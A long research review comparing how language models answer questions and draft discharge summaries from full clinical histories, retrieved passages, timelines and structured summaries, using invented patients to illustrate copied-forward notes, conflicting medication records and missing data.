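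For some models, retrieval lowered the cost with little loss of accuracy. Answering all the questions with Haiku cost $25.76 from the full history and $18.61 from retrieved visits, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.7%. With the full history, the larger Sonnet cost $106 and scored 69.8%, slightly below Haiku.

### Where the timeline won and lost

The questions included 1,500 that asked for a laboratory value on a given date and 1,500 that had no answer in the conversation. Together these made up almost half of the total, so the overall scores depend heavily on those two tasks, and the ranking changes from task to task.

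| Task | Full history | Retrieved visits | Timeline | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give a laboratory value | 78–84% | 74–80% | 89–92% | 35–36% |
| Describe a trend over several visits | 26–47% | 27–43% | 21–41% | 26–34% |
| Recall a treatment | 87–97% | 86–94% | 51–69% | 35–51% |
| Compare patients | 50–54% | 39–47% | 52–61% | 39–44% |
| Abstain when the answer is missing | 70–91% | 71–92% | 44–66% | 74–94% |

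The timeline was best for laboratory values with all four models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to there being less distracting text around each number. The timeline did far worse on treatments, where each question had four options, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. A model working from a timeline like this might report Mrs Hale's kidney results correctly for each day but misstate what her doctors did about them.

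Models did not assess trends reliably with any version of the record. Even with the full history, they got the direction and size of a change right in fewer than half of the cases. The full history contained every value, so retrieval can't be the main obstacle. Ordinary software could avoid the problem by calculating the change in creatinine from the timeline and passing the result to the model.

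The abstention questions were about a test result or drug that the conversation didn't mention, so the correct reply was that there wasn't enough information. Models given the timeline failed to reply this way in 34–56% of cases. Many of these failures would become hallucinations in a report. When models were given the full history, about 54% of the genuine failures were invented values, so models made up a value more often than they used one from the wrong visit.

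Part of the timeline's poor score could be an artefact. Wang and colleagues based these questions on events that were in the hospital database but missing from the generated conversation. If they built the timeline from the database, it could contain some of the answers that the scoring treats as missing, and a model would lose marks for reporting them correctly.

Models abstained most reliably when they had read only the latest visit, in 88–99% of cases. These rates overstate how well the models did, because a model that always abstained would score 100%, and with the latest visit alone the same models gave only 12–16% of the laboratory values. Longer histories do make abstention less reliable, though, because they give a model more material from which to assemble a plausible answer, so more context can reduce omissions while increasing hallucinations.

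### A finding without its reason

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a summary keeps the connection between two facts. In some conversations, they inserted a sentence stating that a physician considered a finding consistent with a particular diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 then summarized the edited conversations, and Mem0 and A-Mem extracted facts and notes from them. Afterwards, the four models had to say whether the physician had made the connection.

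The test had 19 inserted sentences, from a subset of 20 patients. Models reading the summary detected none of them. Models reading the Mem0 or A-Mem material detected at most one (5.3%), and Haiku and Sonnet detected none. The researchers inspected the stored material and found that it usually still had the laboratory result but not the physician's explanation of it. Using a stronger model to answer the questions made no difference because the sentence was already gone.

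In Mrs Hale's case, this kind of summary might include both "creatinine raised" and "ramipril stopped" but omit that the first was the reason for the second. Every statement in it would be true, yet a doctor who later found her blood pressure high could restart the drug without knowing why the hospital had stopped it.

Nineteen sentences is a small sample. If 15% of such connections survived summarizing, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty. But a 15% survival rate would also be a bad result, so the small sample doesn't weaken the conclusion much. The test also covered only one very short summary and two general-purpose memory systems. The fixed fields in Mrs Hale's example had room for a reason ("because of worsening kidney tests"), and Wang and colleagues did not run this version of the test on their timeline.

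In a larger version of the test, with 600 questions, the sentence was added after the summaries, memories and timelines were complete. Models reading the full history answered 87–94% correctly, and those reading retrieved visits 77–87%. The other four methods scored about 50%, the same as always answering no, because their material was prepared before the sentence was added. This shows that a summary will miss a change of plan made on a ward round if nobody regenerates it, but it doesn't measure how well the methods summarize.

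All of these results come from conversations that a model wrote from coded data, so the text lacks the copied paragraphs, abbreviations and disagreements of real notes. The researchers themselves checked 370 of the questions and agreed with the automatic answer for 366, which confirms the marking but doesn't show that the conversations are realistic. The test compared the eight versions on equal terms, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether they would rank in the same order on hospital notes.

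### Histories too long for the model

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The study also used generated conversations based on MIMIC-IV, but its 100 histories were much longer, averaging about 30 admissions and 35,000 tokens. Four small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions, 286 of which contained a false premise that the model was supposed to reject.

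Every version except the full history was limited to 7,000 tokens. One used the most recent admissions, and another retrieved passages of the original text. A third retrieved short facts that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had extracted from each admission, and the fourth combined passages and facts. Another AI model graded the answers.

| What the model read | Answerable questions, four models | Answerable questions, without Mistral | False premises, four models |
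| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 44.8% | 57.4% | 14.8% |
| Most recent admissions | 44.3% | 40.2% | 30.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9% | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Retrieved facts | 50.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
| Passages and facts | 63.1% | 61.8% | 30.9% |

The four models scored an average of 17 points higher with retrieved passages than with the full history. Most of that gap comes from Mistral-7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history, and the rest counted as wrong. Without Mistral, the gap is less than 3 points.

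Much of retrieval's remaining advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, which could take in only 32,000 tokens. More than half of the histories were longer than that, so its "full" history was often incomplete. It scored 56.9% with the full history and 64.3% with retrieved passages. The other two models could fit every history in full, and they scored nearly the same with either method. GLM-4-9B scored 63.3% with the full history and 64.3% with passages, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.1% and 51.5%. The study is good evidence for retrieval when the record is too long for the model. When the record fit, the main benefit was a shorter input that took less computing to process.

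Models did consistently worse with retrieved facts than with retrieved passages. On questions about the reasons for a care plan, each model scored between 15 and 19 points lower with facts. The drop was about as large on other questions about a single admission. Qwen3-4B could extract at most ten facts from each admission, and anything it left out could not be retrieved.

But extracted facts can preserve a reason. In a published example, a model is asked why doctors had paused Coumadin, a blood thinner. The stored fact includes the reason, a risk of bleeding from a tube, and the model answers correctly. Akinrele and colleagues had asked for self-contained facts that kept details such as timing, negation and uncertainty. A developer can therefore ask for the connection that Wang and colleagues' summaries lost, though nobody has measured how often the request succeeds.

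Using the newest material worked badly when the evidence was old, as it did in the Stanford test by Cahoon and colleagues. Given the most recent admissions, Qwen was 84% accurate when the evidence was at most two admissions back, but 36% accurate when it was more than 20 back. Given passages and facts together, Qwen was 61% accurate when the evidence was more than 20 admissions back.

That 36% is suspiciously high. Seven thousand tokens covers only about six admissions of average length, so the input should usually have left out the evidence. Mistral scored 54% under the same conditions. Later admissions may have repeated the information, or some questions may be easy to guess. The marking was also imprecise, since a second AI judge disagreed with the first on 21% of answers. A difference of a few points isn't enough to choose one method over another.

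Questions with false premises are a harder test of abstention than questions about a missing laboratory value. "Why did the doctors restart ramipril on day four?" prompts the model to supply a reason, when the correct response is that they didn't restart it. Even with retrieved facts, the models answered only a third of these questions correctly on average. A report template can introduce a false premise in the same way. "Describe the follow-up appointment" presumes that there is one, a problem avoided by writing "List any follow-up appointments, or write 'none recorded'" instead.

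### Real notes, and questions that span several of them

Generated conversations leave out much of what makes a chart hard to read. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) used real notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with questions that clinicians had written or checked. Its retrieval method combined keyword and vector search, reranked the results and put them in date order. The model received either the matching 512-token passages or the whole notes they came from.

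The results below are for patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes. In EHRNoteQA the answer may be spread over several discharge summaries, while in EHR-DS-QA it is in a single note. An AI judge scored the answers for correctness, and the ranges cover three settings for the number of retrieved passages.

| What the model read | Several notes, Qwen2.5 7B | Several notes, Qwen2.5 32B | Single note, Qwen2.5 7B | Single note, Qwen2.5 32B |
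| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notes | 66.9 | 62.5 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Only the relevant notes | 72.4 | 74.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Retrieved passages | 58.1–64.0 | 60.4–73.5 | 54.2–59.3 | 55.7–60.5 |
| Whole notes around the passages | 65.5–72.7 | 67.5–72.0 | 50.7–53.6 | 51.2–55.1 |

The second row is only a reference point, because a working system can't identify the relevant notes in advance. Both models did better with only those notes than with the full record, so the other notes made their performance worse. Retrieval can filter out some of those other notes, but the best way to do it depended on the question. Short passages worked better when the answer was in one note. Whole notes were safer when the answer was spread over several, and on those questions the smaller model did worse with short passages than without retrieval.

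Writing a hospital course is much closer to the second kind of task. A search that finds the sentence about stopping ramipril is more useful if the model also gets the rest of that day's note, including the kidney results and the plan to recheck them.

AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that retrieval with reranking outperforms the full record, which slightly overstates their results. They compared six retrieval settings with one version of the full record, and the best setting varied by model and dataset, but a developer has to choose a setting before seeing the results. They also used Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models under test, as the AI judge.

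The researchers also compared retrieval with the full record by type of question, using a combination of three scores. Gemini 3 Flash sorted 185 of the longer EHRNoteQA cases into categories. Retrieval scored higher on 29 of the 47 questions about matters such as discharge instructions or a patient's mental state, and the full record scored higher on 13. The two methods were level on questions about specific facts, such as a drug or test result.

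The full record did better on questions about the order of events or changes over time, winning 22 of 41 against 15 for retrieval. In a manual review of 41 other difficult cases, it also won seven of ten such questions, against three for retrieval. This fits the idea that cutting up a record breaks its continuity, but with so few questions, both results could easily be chance. I would treat this as a possible weakness of retrieval that still needs testing.

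### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest once the length of the record is set beside the result.

| Study | Text | Typical length | Models | Full record against retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Generated conversations | 5,900 tokens | Four, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full record ahead by 1–4 points |
| Akinrele and colleagues | Generated conversations | 35,000 tokens | Four with 3–9 billion parameters | Level when the record fitted, retrieval ahead when it didn't |
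| AlMannaa and colleagues | Real notes | 9,000 or 46,000 tokens, depending on the dataset | Four with 7–32 billion parameters | Retrieval usually ahead at its best setting |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Real notes | 400 notes | Nine, up to Claude Opus 4.7 | Vector search level with the newest notes or ahead |

Selecting text has little to offer when a record is short, because a model overlooks little of it. Models overlook more as the record grows, and eventually some of the text no longer fits in the context window. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 13–14 points lower for the longest quarter of histories than for the shortest, but patients with long histories were also sicker. No experiment here varied length alone, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

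For a stay like Mrs Hale's, with five days of notes, it makes sense to start by giving the model all of them. For a patient with years of notes, the evidence better supports retrieving whole notes and arranging them by date than using either a short summary or isolated passages. A timeline is worth adding for laboratory values, but these results are evidence against using it as the only source for treatments. Adding a condensed version to the original text may not help much overall. In the tests by Akinrele and colleagues, passages and facts together scored about one point higher than passages alone.

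### Unsupported claims from 100 synthetic patients

Tests that grade a single answer can miss other claims the model adds. One experiment with GPT-4o-mini counted unsupported claims in clinical text about 100 synthetic patients, with three runs for each patient. The rate of unsupported claims was 5.0% for the baseline model and 43.6% when the model retrieved passages from the raw clinical text. The rate was 8.4% when the model wrote from structured data that recorded the provenance of each fact, and 21.1% when an agent used the same data in several steps and verified its work.

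The abstract describes 8.4% as a 40% reduction from the baseline, but 8.4% (confidence interval 6.7–10.3%) is 68% higher than the baseline of 5.0% (3.8–6.4%), and the intervals don't overlap. It is 81% lower than the figure for retrieval. The figures therefore support structured data over retrieval from raw text, but not over the baseline.

The baseline's importance depends on what data the model was given, which the abstract does not specify. A model without patient data might write mostly general advice and make few claims about the patient that could be wrong. If it had the complete case, 5.0% would be an argument for using neither safeguard on short records. Until that is clear, the eightfold increase with retrieval is a poor estimate of retrieval's effect on a report, especially because it differs so much from the results of the question tests.

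The agent made two and a half times as many unsupported claims as the single pass from structured data, but it missed the fewest contraindications (4%) and clinicians rated it the most useful. A hospital that chose a system based on which output its doctors preferred could therefore end up with more unsupported claims.

### When extra text breaks the output

Mistral failed to produce valid answers from long histories, and a similar failure occurred with retrieval. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models invent lung cancer records for use as training data. In one condition, each prompt also included two research abstracts from PubMed. Software then checked whether each record had every required field complete, used terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and gave a cancer stage consistent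 with the rest of the record.

| Model | Records passing without retrieval | Records passing with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.5% | 100% |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 22.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o had no room to improve. ClinicalCamel, a model with medical training, already had trouble filling in the fields, and the extra text made its output much worse. From about the 85th record onwards, the vocabulary check recognized almost none of it.

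Llama's improvement is less convincing. All 24 of its failures without retrieval were on the vocabulary check. But Challa and colleagues generated three other batches with Llama in the same way, without retrieval, and every record in them passed that check. The 87.5% may reflect one bad batch more than a weakness that the abstracts corrected.

These records described no real patient, so passing the checks means only that a record was complete and consistent, not that it matched the facts of a case. The collapse is still relevant to hospitals that run smaller models on their own computers. A model that can fill in a discharge template from one page of notes may stop following the template when retrieval adds several more pages, and a hospital can find this out only by testing that model.

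## Incomplete, outdated and contradictory records

Most tests of retrieval and structured summaries use questions whose answers are in the record. In practice, a record may lack the answer, give an outdated one, or give two that disagree. Retrieval and structured summaries don't correct these faults, and they can make a faulty record look more reliable than it is.

### Four faults in one patient's record

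Mr Dunn, an invented patient aged 71, takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat and enters hospital on 10 May with heart failure. The admission note contains the line "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, continue", and the doctors copy it into each morning's note. On the evening of 12 May, he passes black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The doctor on duty stops the drug and writes "Melaena, Hb down, DOAC held" (DOACs are the class of blood thinners that includes apixaban). The morning notes from 13 to 16 May still contain the line continuing apixaban. Mr Dunn goes home on 16 May, and a model drafts his discharge summary.

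The apixaban line is copied-forward text, or text carried from an earlier note into a later one whether or not it is still true. It is one of four faults in his record.

| Fault | Mr Dunn's record | Retrieval | Structured summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never recorded | He was taking ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding, and nobody wrote it down | Has nothing to find | Can show an empty field |
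| Out of reach | A letter at another hospital describes an earlier bleed | Finds it only if the search covers that hospital | Can list the sources searched |
| Outdated | Four notes written after the drug was stopped say to continue it | May return the copies and miss the stop | May list the drug as current |
| Contradictory | On 15 May a cardiologist advises restarting apixaban in a week, and a gastroenterologist advises waiting for a clinic review | May return only one opinion | May keep only one opinion |

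The doctor stopped Mr Dunn's apixaban two days after the admission note, so we can tell from the dates whether he was still taking it. We can't use dates to decide whether he should restart it, because both specialists wrote on the same day and both opinions are current.

### How common the faults are

Clinicians routinely copy text from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and half from someone else's.

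Much copied text is harmless, but *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* found that it is often wrong in intensive care notes. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes written by trainee doctors in 2022 with orders, drug charts, scan reports and other sources from the previous 24 hours. The copied text contained 521 errors, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one. Of these errors, 320 were omissions of something that had happened, such as a new antibiotic. Another 143 described something different from what had happened, and 58 described a situation that had since changed.

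The last group probably understates how much text was outdated, because the second group may include outdated text too. The researchers' example of the second group is a note that says to continue heparin, another blood thinner, after the drug chart shows that it was stopped. This is the same error as Mr Dunn's, and the line may well have been true when it was first written. The review covered one unit and had one reviewer, so the 86% may not apply elsewhere. Copying was the source of the problem, and the copied share of trainees' notes in that unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

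Medication lists often disagree. In *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026) compared what 751 older Dutch patients said they took with the lists held by their family doctors and pharmacists. The three sources disagreed on at least one prescribed drug for 71.9% of patients, and on 21.8% of the drugs overall. The data are from 2010 to 2012, so better links between computer systems may have reduced these discrepancies since.

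More recent figures from a Munich hospital are no better. In *REAMINAS*, vom Hofe, Günther and colleagues (2026) compared the drugs that emergency doctors had recorded for 256 patients with lists that pharmacists compiled from interviews and other sources. They found unintentional discrepancies for 212 patients (82.8%), and 60% of the discrepancies were drugs missing from the doctors' lists.

Clinicians can miss records held elsewhere even where hospitals can exchange them. *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), a brief from the US government's health technology office (ONC), reports that 71% of hospitals had routine access to the outside information they needed, but only 42% said their clinicians routinely used it. *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing* cites a study in which 26%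 of patients in England who went to hospital more than once within a year between 2013 and 2015 attended more than one hospital trust. An exchange may also supply only part of the outside record. The review *Health Information Exchange* describes a comparison of two American sources in which one could hold a patient's laboratory results and the other the medications.

Facts that nobody recorded are the hardest to count, but the Dutch home visits give a partial view. Of the discrepancies that Bosch-Lenders and colleagues found, 32.4% were prescribed drugs that only the patient mentioned.

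### Five copies of one outdated line

Suppose the software searches Mr Dunn's notes for "current anticoagulant, apixaban" and gives the model the top five passages. The copied line is in seven notes, one for each day from 10 to 16 May. If the seven passages are identical, they have the same vectors and keyword scores, so they all rank either above or below the evening note of 12 May, which records the stop. That note will probably rank below them, because it contains neither "anticoagulant" nor "apixaban". It would then be eighth at best, and the model would not receive it.

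The model then receives five matching notes that look like separate evidence but all repeat one decision from 10 May. K would have to be at least eight to include the stop, and every extra day in hospital could add another copy. Reranking might not help, since each copy answers the question more directly than "DOAC held" does.

Removing duplicates frees four of the five places, but the order of events is then correct only if the software keeps the oldest copy. If it keeps the newest, the model receives "continue" dated 16 May and "held" dated 12 May, and will reasonably infer that the doctors restarted the drug.

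Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, describe TRACE, a program that removes duplicated text and text that came from templates. It finds duplicates using data that Epic's software stores about which notes a doctor copied from, and keeps only the oldest copy. Across the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients, this cut the text by 47.3%. On tests of extracting facts from transplant and maternity records, the average F1 score changed by no more than 0.009.

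Those tests asked about matters such as which other diseases a transplant patient had. The answers rarely reverse within a week, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the program helps with a drug that doctors stop and start. TRACE also ignores matches shorter than 50 characters. The apixaban line has 35, so the program would remove the later copies only if they were part of a longer copied block. If the doctors restarted apixaban and pasted the old block back in, the program would delete the evidence of the restart.

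*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for analysing the language of intensive care notes, suggests giving heavily duplicated notes less weight or abstaining on them. That seems too blunt for a clinical report. The note of 14 May might be 90% copied but also contain the only sentence about the endoscopy findings. Weighting each sentence by when it first appeared would keep that sentence and still discount the apixaban line.

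### Errors that models add to the record

Models increasingly write the notes that other models later read. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how this affects hospital-course drafts. They added redundant notes to the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, then had seven open models write the hospital course from the longer records.

Copied human text did little damage with the main model, Gemma-4-26B, even when it made up half of the record. AI-written summaries of the earlier notes did more, lowering the accuracy rating of the drafts by 0.47 points on a five-point scale compared with copied snippets of the same length. Copied notes that a model had reworded without changing their content had no measurable effect, so the damage came from what the summaries contained and left out.

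The result for copied text offers limited reassurance, because Liu and colleagues scored the overall similarity and quality of each draft, and one outdated drug would hardly change such a score. In their second experiment, they had a model add one unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to an existing note. The diagnosis reappeared in the main model's draft in 24.6% of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not, yet the quality scores did not detectably change.

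The drafts nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as fact. But a clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of drafts judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician judged five of the seven likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

This creates a risk for structured summaries too. If Mr Dunn's summary wrongly lists apixaban as current and the hospital files it in his chart, the next model may treat it as further evidence that he takes the drug. The hospital could prevent this by labelling machine-written text and excluding it from the source record for later reports, but it would have to decide what to do with text that a doctor has checked and signed.

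### A field that keeps the disagreement

Suppose the structured summary has one single-value field for blood thinners. "Apixaban" would be false, and although "none" would be true on the day of discharge, the report-writing model could not recover the bleed or the unresolved question of whether to restart from that field.

A field with several parts can keep all of this.

| Part of the field | Entry |
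| --- | --- |
| Drug | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
| Status | Stopped |
| Date of status | 12 May, evening |
| Source | Duty doctor's note, 12 May; drug chart, last dose 12 May, morning |
| Reason | Black stools and falling blood count |
| Outdated statements | Morning notes, 13 to 16 May, "continue", copied from 10 May |
| Disagreement | Cardiology, 15 May: restart in one week. Gastroenterology, 15 May: wait for clinic review |
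| Decision | None recorded |

From these rows, the model can write that the doctors stopped apixaban on 12 May after suspected bleeding, and that the two specialists disagree about restarting it. The last row identifies a specific issue for the doctor checking the draft to settle before Mr Dunn leaves. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of what clinical experts need from tools that extract data from notes, likewise suggests that such tools should flag conflicts and uncertainty for the user.

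However, showing every mismatch would overwhelm the user. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 drug mentions in clinic notes with the coded medication history. Only 16.71% had an exact match at the same visit, so software that flagged all the rest would flag five mentions out of six. The match rate rose to 90.22% when the researchers also accepted the same ingredient or the same broad type of drug within 30 days of the note.

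Most of the failed matches were therefore differences in wording or timing and may not have been real conflicts. But the looser rule can hide a real conflict by matching apixaban in a note to a different blood thinner in the coded list. A discharge summary should explain a switch between the two. A safer rule would allow differences in brand name and date but treat a different ingredient as a different drug.

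In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 105 MIMIC-III notes against the hospital's coded tables. The tables did not support 2,195 of the 8,042 items checked (27%). For discharge summaries, the figure was 1,456 of 3,497 (42%). The annotators used the same label whether the tables said something different or had no matching entry, so these are not all contradictions. A system that shows conflicts to doctors needs to separate the two cases.

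Kwon and colleagues also built an automated checker. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found and correctly labelled 77% of the items in discharge summaries under the more lenient of two standards. The most common error with every model they tried was reaching a conclusion before collecting enough evidence. In Mr Dunn's case, a checker of this kind might find the apixaban order of 10 May and treat it as support for "continue" without checking whether the order had ended.

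Doctors don't always correct a record after a correct warning. At the Munich hospital, pharmacists found 433 differences between the drugs that patients took at home and the drugs prescribed on the emergency ward, and reported them to the doctors. The doctors resolved 107 of them on the ward or within two days of a transfer. Of the 215 unresolved differences that vom Hofe and colleagues could follow to the end of the stay, 137 (63.7%) were still in the discharge letter. Software that finds a conflict in a draft may therefore need to prevent the doctor from signing it until someone deals with the conflict.

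### Rules for choosing between sources

The simplest rule is to prefer the newest statement, but it works only if each statement is dated by when someone first made it or when the event it describes happened. Using the date of the note gives the wrong answer for Mr Dunn, because the copied line of 16 May is newer than the stop. A letter typed on 14 May about a clinic visit on 6 May describes his drugs as they were on 6 May.

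Another rule is to prefer the more authoritative source, but which source that is depends on the question. The drug chart is the best evidence of what nurses gave Mr Dunn in hospital, but it doesn't cover the plan after discharge or what he took at home. He, his family or his pharmacist would know more about what he took at home. A sensible system therefore ranks the sources separately for each kind of fact. Yuan and colleagues' LCDS does something similar for each field, but its weakness is that it falls back on an older list when the preferred document is missing.

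Coded lists also become outdated, so they should not automatically outrank notes. In *Using a Living Lab to Refine an Electronic Prescribing Workflow*, a study of electronic prescriptions in Germany, one participant complained that after a switch to a new drug "the old one still pops up" on the medication plan. A list like this shows what someone once prescribed, but the drugs a nurse gave are recorded on the drug chart.

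Neither rule should determine whether Mr Dunn restarts apixaban. Both specialists are authorities, and both wrote on 15 May. If software picked the later note, a decision that weighs the risk of a stroke against that of another bleed would depend on which specialist finished writing last. The report should give both opinions, and a doctor should decide.

### MedBeads and linked corrections

Choosing between sources would be easier if each correction stayed attached to the statement it corrects. Nakajima (2026), in *MedBeads*, proposes a record that works this way. It stores each item, such as an order, result or note, as a separate object called a bead. The software calculates each bead's identifier from its content, so nobody can overwrite an entry unnoticed, because the identifier would change too.

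A clinician corrects an entry by adding a new bead that points back to the old one and either amends or retracts it. When the software assembles the input for a model, it follows these links, leaves out retracted entries and replaces amended ones with the current version. A valid retraction overrides everything else. An amendment takes effect only with the required clinical sign-off, and if two amendments compete, the software chooses between them by recorded time. The old versions remain available, so an investigator can later reconstruct what the model received.

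MedBeads also lists the entries it left out when it stops following links at a preset limit or reaches its token limit. Ordinary top-K retrieval usually gives the model a fixed number of passages, such as five, without indicating that there were others.

The design would help most with formal corrections, such as a diagnosis that a doctor withdraws, and less with Mr Dunn's copied lines. The order was correct on 10 May, so there is nothing to retract, and ending it would update the coded medication list. But each morning's note is a new entry that repeats the old sentence. A model that reads those four notes will still find "continue" unless someone amends them or software links the sentence to the order.

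Nakajima converted the records of 1,135 synthetic patients into about 960,000 beads and showed that the software could rebuild its links from them. The design can therefore work as a database, but Nakajima did not test whether models write more accurate reports from it and says that comparative studies are still needed.

### What silence in the record means

Mr Dunn's notes don't mention ibuprofen. How much this lowers the chance that he takes it depends on how reliably the hospital records the drug. Suppose that 20% of similar patients take ibuprofen and that the notes mention it for only 30% of those who do. Among patients whose notes don't mention it, the share who take it is:

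(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15

The lack of any mention in the notes lowers the probability that the patient takes the drug only from 20% to 15%. If the notes mentioned the drug for 95% of the patients who take it, the probability would fall to about 1%, and the lack of a mention would be good evidence that the patient doesn't take it.

The Munich study suggests that real drugs differ this much. The emergency doctors' records had 0.24 apixaban discrepancies for every patient the pharmacists found to be taking the drug. For ibuprofen, which people can buy without a prescription, the figure was 0.91. A missing entry is therefore much weaker evidence that a patient isn't taking the drug when the drug is ibuprofen than when it is apixaban.

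A summary field should distinguish "patient says he does not take ibuprofen", "no mention in hospital notes, 10 to 16 May" and "not searched". A model can turn any of these into "no ibuprofen use", but only the first comes close to supporting it. Other data can fill some of the gaps. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, for example, links American patients' records to insurance claims to look for care missing from the records. A claim would show that a pharmacy supplied Mr Dunn with a prescribed drug, but not that he took it. It would usually miss ibuprofen he bought himself.

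### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiology provides an example of models filling a gap in the record. Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, so their reports often include words such as "unchanged" and "worsening". Developers often train models on these reports paired with only the new X-ray. A single image can't show whether anything has changed, so the model learns to write "unchanged" because similar reports often do.

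Suppose Mr Dunn's chest X-ray on 10 May shows fluid around the lungs, and his earlier X-rays are at the other hospital. If a model writes that the fluid is "unchanged", his doctors may think it has been there for months and not look for a recent cause.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, tested whether better training data reduces these invented comparisons. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on a single image per report. A second version also received additional views, the reason for the scan, the technique used, and up to two earlier studies where they existed. It could therefore learn to make comparisons only when there was an earlier study.

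The researchers then gave both versions new images without any of this context and counted reports that contained at least one of 33 comparison words or phrases.

| Section of the report | Trained on images alone | Trained with context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

Training with context roughly halved the problem of comparisons the model had no basis for in the findings section, but a quarter of the impressions still contained one. The count is approximate because the word list includes "increased" and "developing", and Park and colleagues' results show that radiologists sometimes use "increased" for something visible in one image.

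Training with context did not by itself make the reports more accurate about disease. On the main test set, when neither model received context during testing, the F1 score for the findings section was 40.2 for the model trained on images alone and 40.6 for the one trained with context. With context in both training and testing, it rose to 43.4. The corresponding scores for the impression section were 52.7, 51.6 and 57.1. Hospitals therefore need to supply the earlier studies when the model writes the report as well as during training. Kang and colleagues did not separately check whether the model's comparisons were correct when it had earlier studies.

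### Testing whether the text is sufficient

A sufficiency check tests whether the text given to the model contains enough information to settle each statement the report needs, before the model writes it. If it doesn't, the system can search again, ask someone, or abstain. The check might be a second prompt to a model or a set of fixed rules.

Mr Dunn's case shows why a general prompt is risky. A model asked whether five notes that say "continue apixaban" are enough to determine his current treatment could reasonably answer yes, because the notes are clear and consistent, and the most recent is from the day of discharge. But they don't show that he is still on apixaban.

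A stricter check could require, for each drug, the status on admission, the latest order, the last dose given, and any plan for after discharge. The system would then detect that it had no order or dose to support the "continue" lines, and would search the drug chart. Ordinary software can do much of this without a model's judgement, but it can't check for facts that nobody thought to list. No check of the available text will reveal a letter held at another hospital, so the system can at most state that it did not search there.

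When the evidence remains insufficient, abstaining is safer than guessing, but models don't abstain reliably. In ClinTraceBench, for example, models that worked from a timeline often answered when they should have abstained. A system can also abstain too readily. If half of a discharge summary reads "not recorded", the next doctor may stop noticing the phrase and overlook the one missing item that matters. It makes sense to state a gap where it could change treatment, as with allergies and blood thinners, and to leave out most other gaps.

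### Asking the clinician

Only a person can close some gaps. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how common these gaps are, using 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States. A model drafted a note from the transcript of each visit, and the researchers compared the draft with the clinician's final note. Another model then assigned a cause to each missing fact.

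| Why the fact was missing from the draft | Share of missing facts |
| --- | --- |
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% |
| It was an examination finding or measurement that nobody said aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers implied it, for example with "same as last time" | 11.2% |
| The clinician used everyday words where the note is more specific | 2.6% |
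| The speech recognition software garbled it | 0.8% |
| Other | 5.6% |

Only 14.9% of the missing facts were omissions in the strict sense, so a model that summarized every transcript perfectly would still lack most of them. Retrieval from the chart could help with another 32.9%. Cohen and colleagues think that asking the clinician a short question could supply about 47%, including the unspoken findings and the implied facts. These percentages are rough because a model assigned the causes and no person checked them.

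They then tested such questions by letting the model, Claude Opus 4.6, ask one question of up to 20 words after each draft, receive an answer of up to five words, and revise the note. It could repeat this up to five times or stop earlier. The "clinician" answering the questions was also a model, with access to the transcript and the final note.

Allowing questions improved completeness only slightly. The drafts contained 46.9% of the facts in the final notes without questions, 48.2% with one question allowed, and 48.8% with five. Billing codes improved much more, with the F1 score rising from 31.4 to 44.3.

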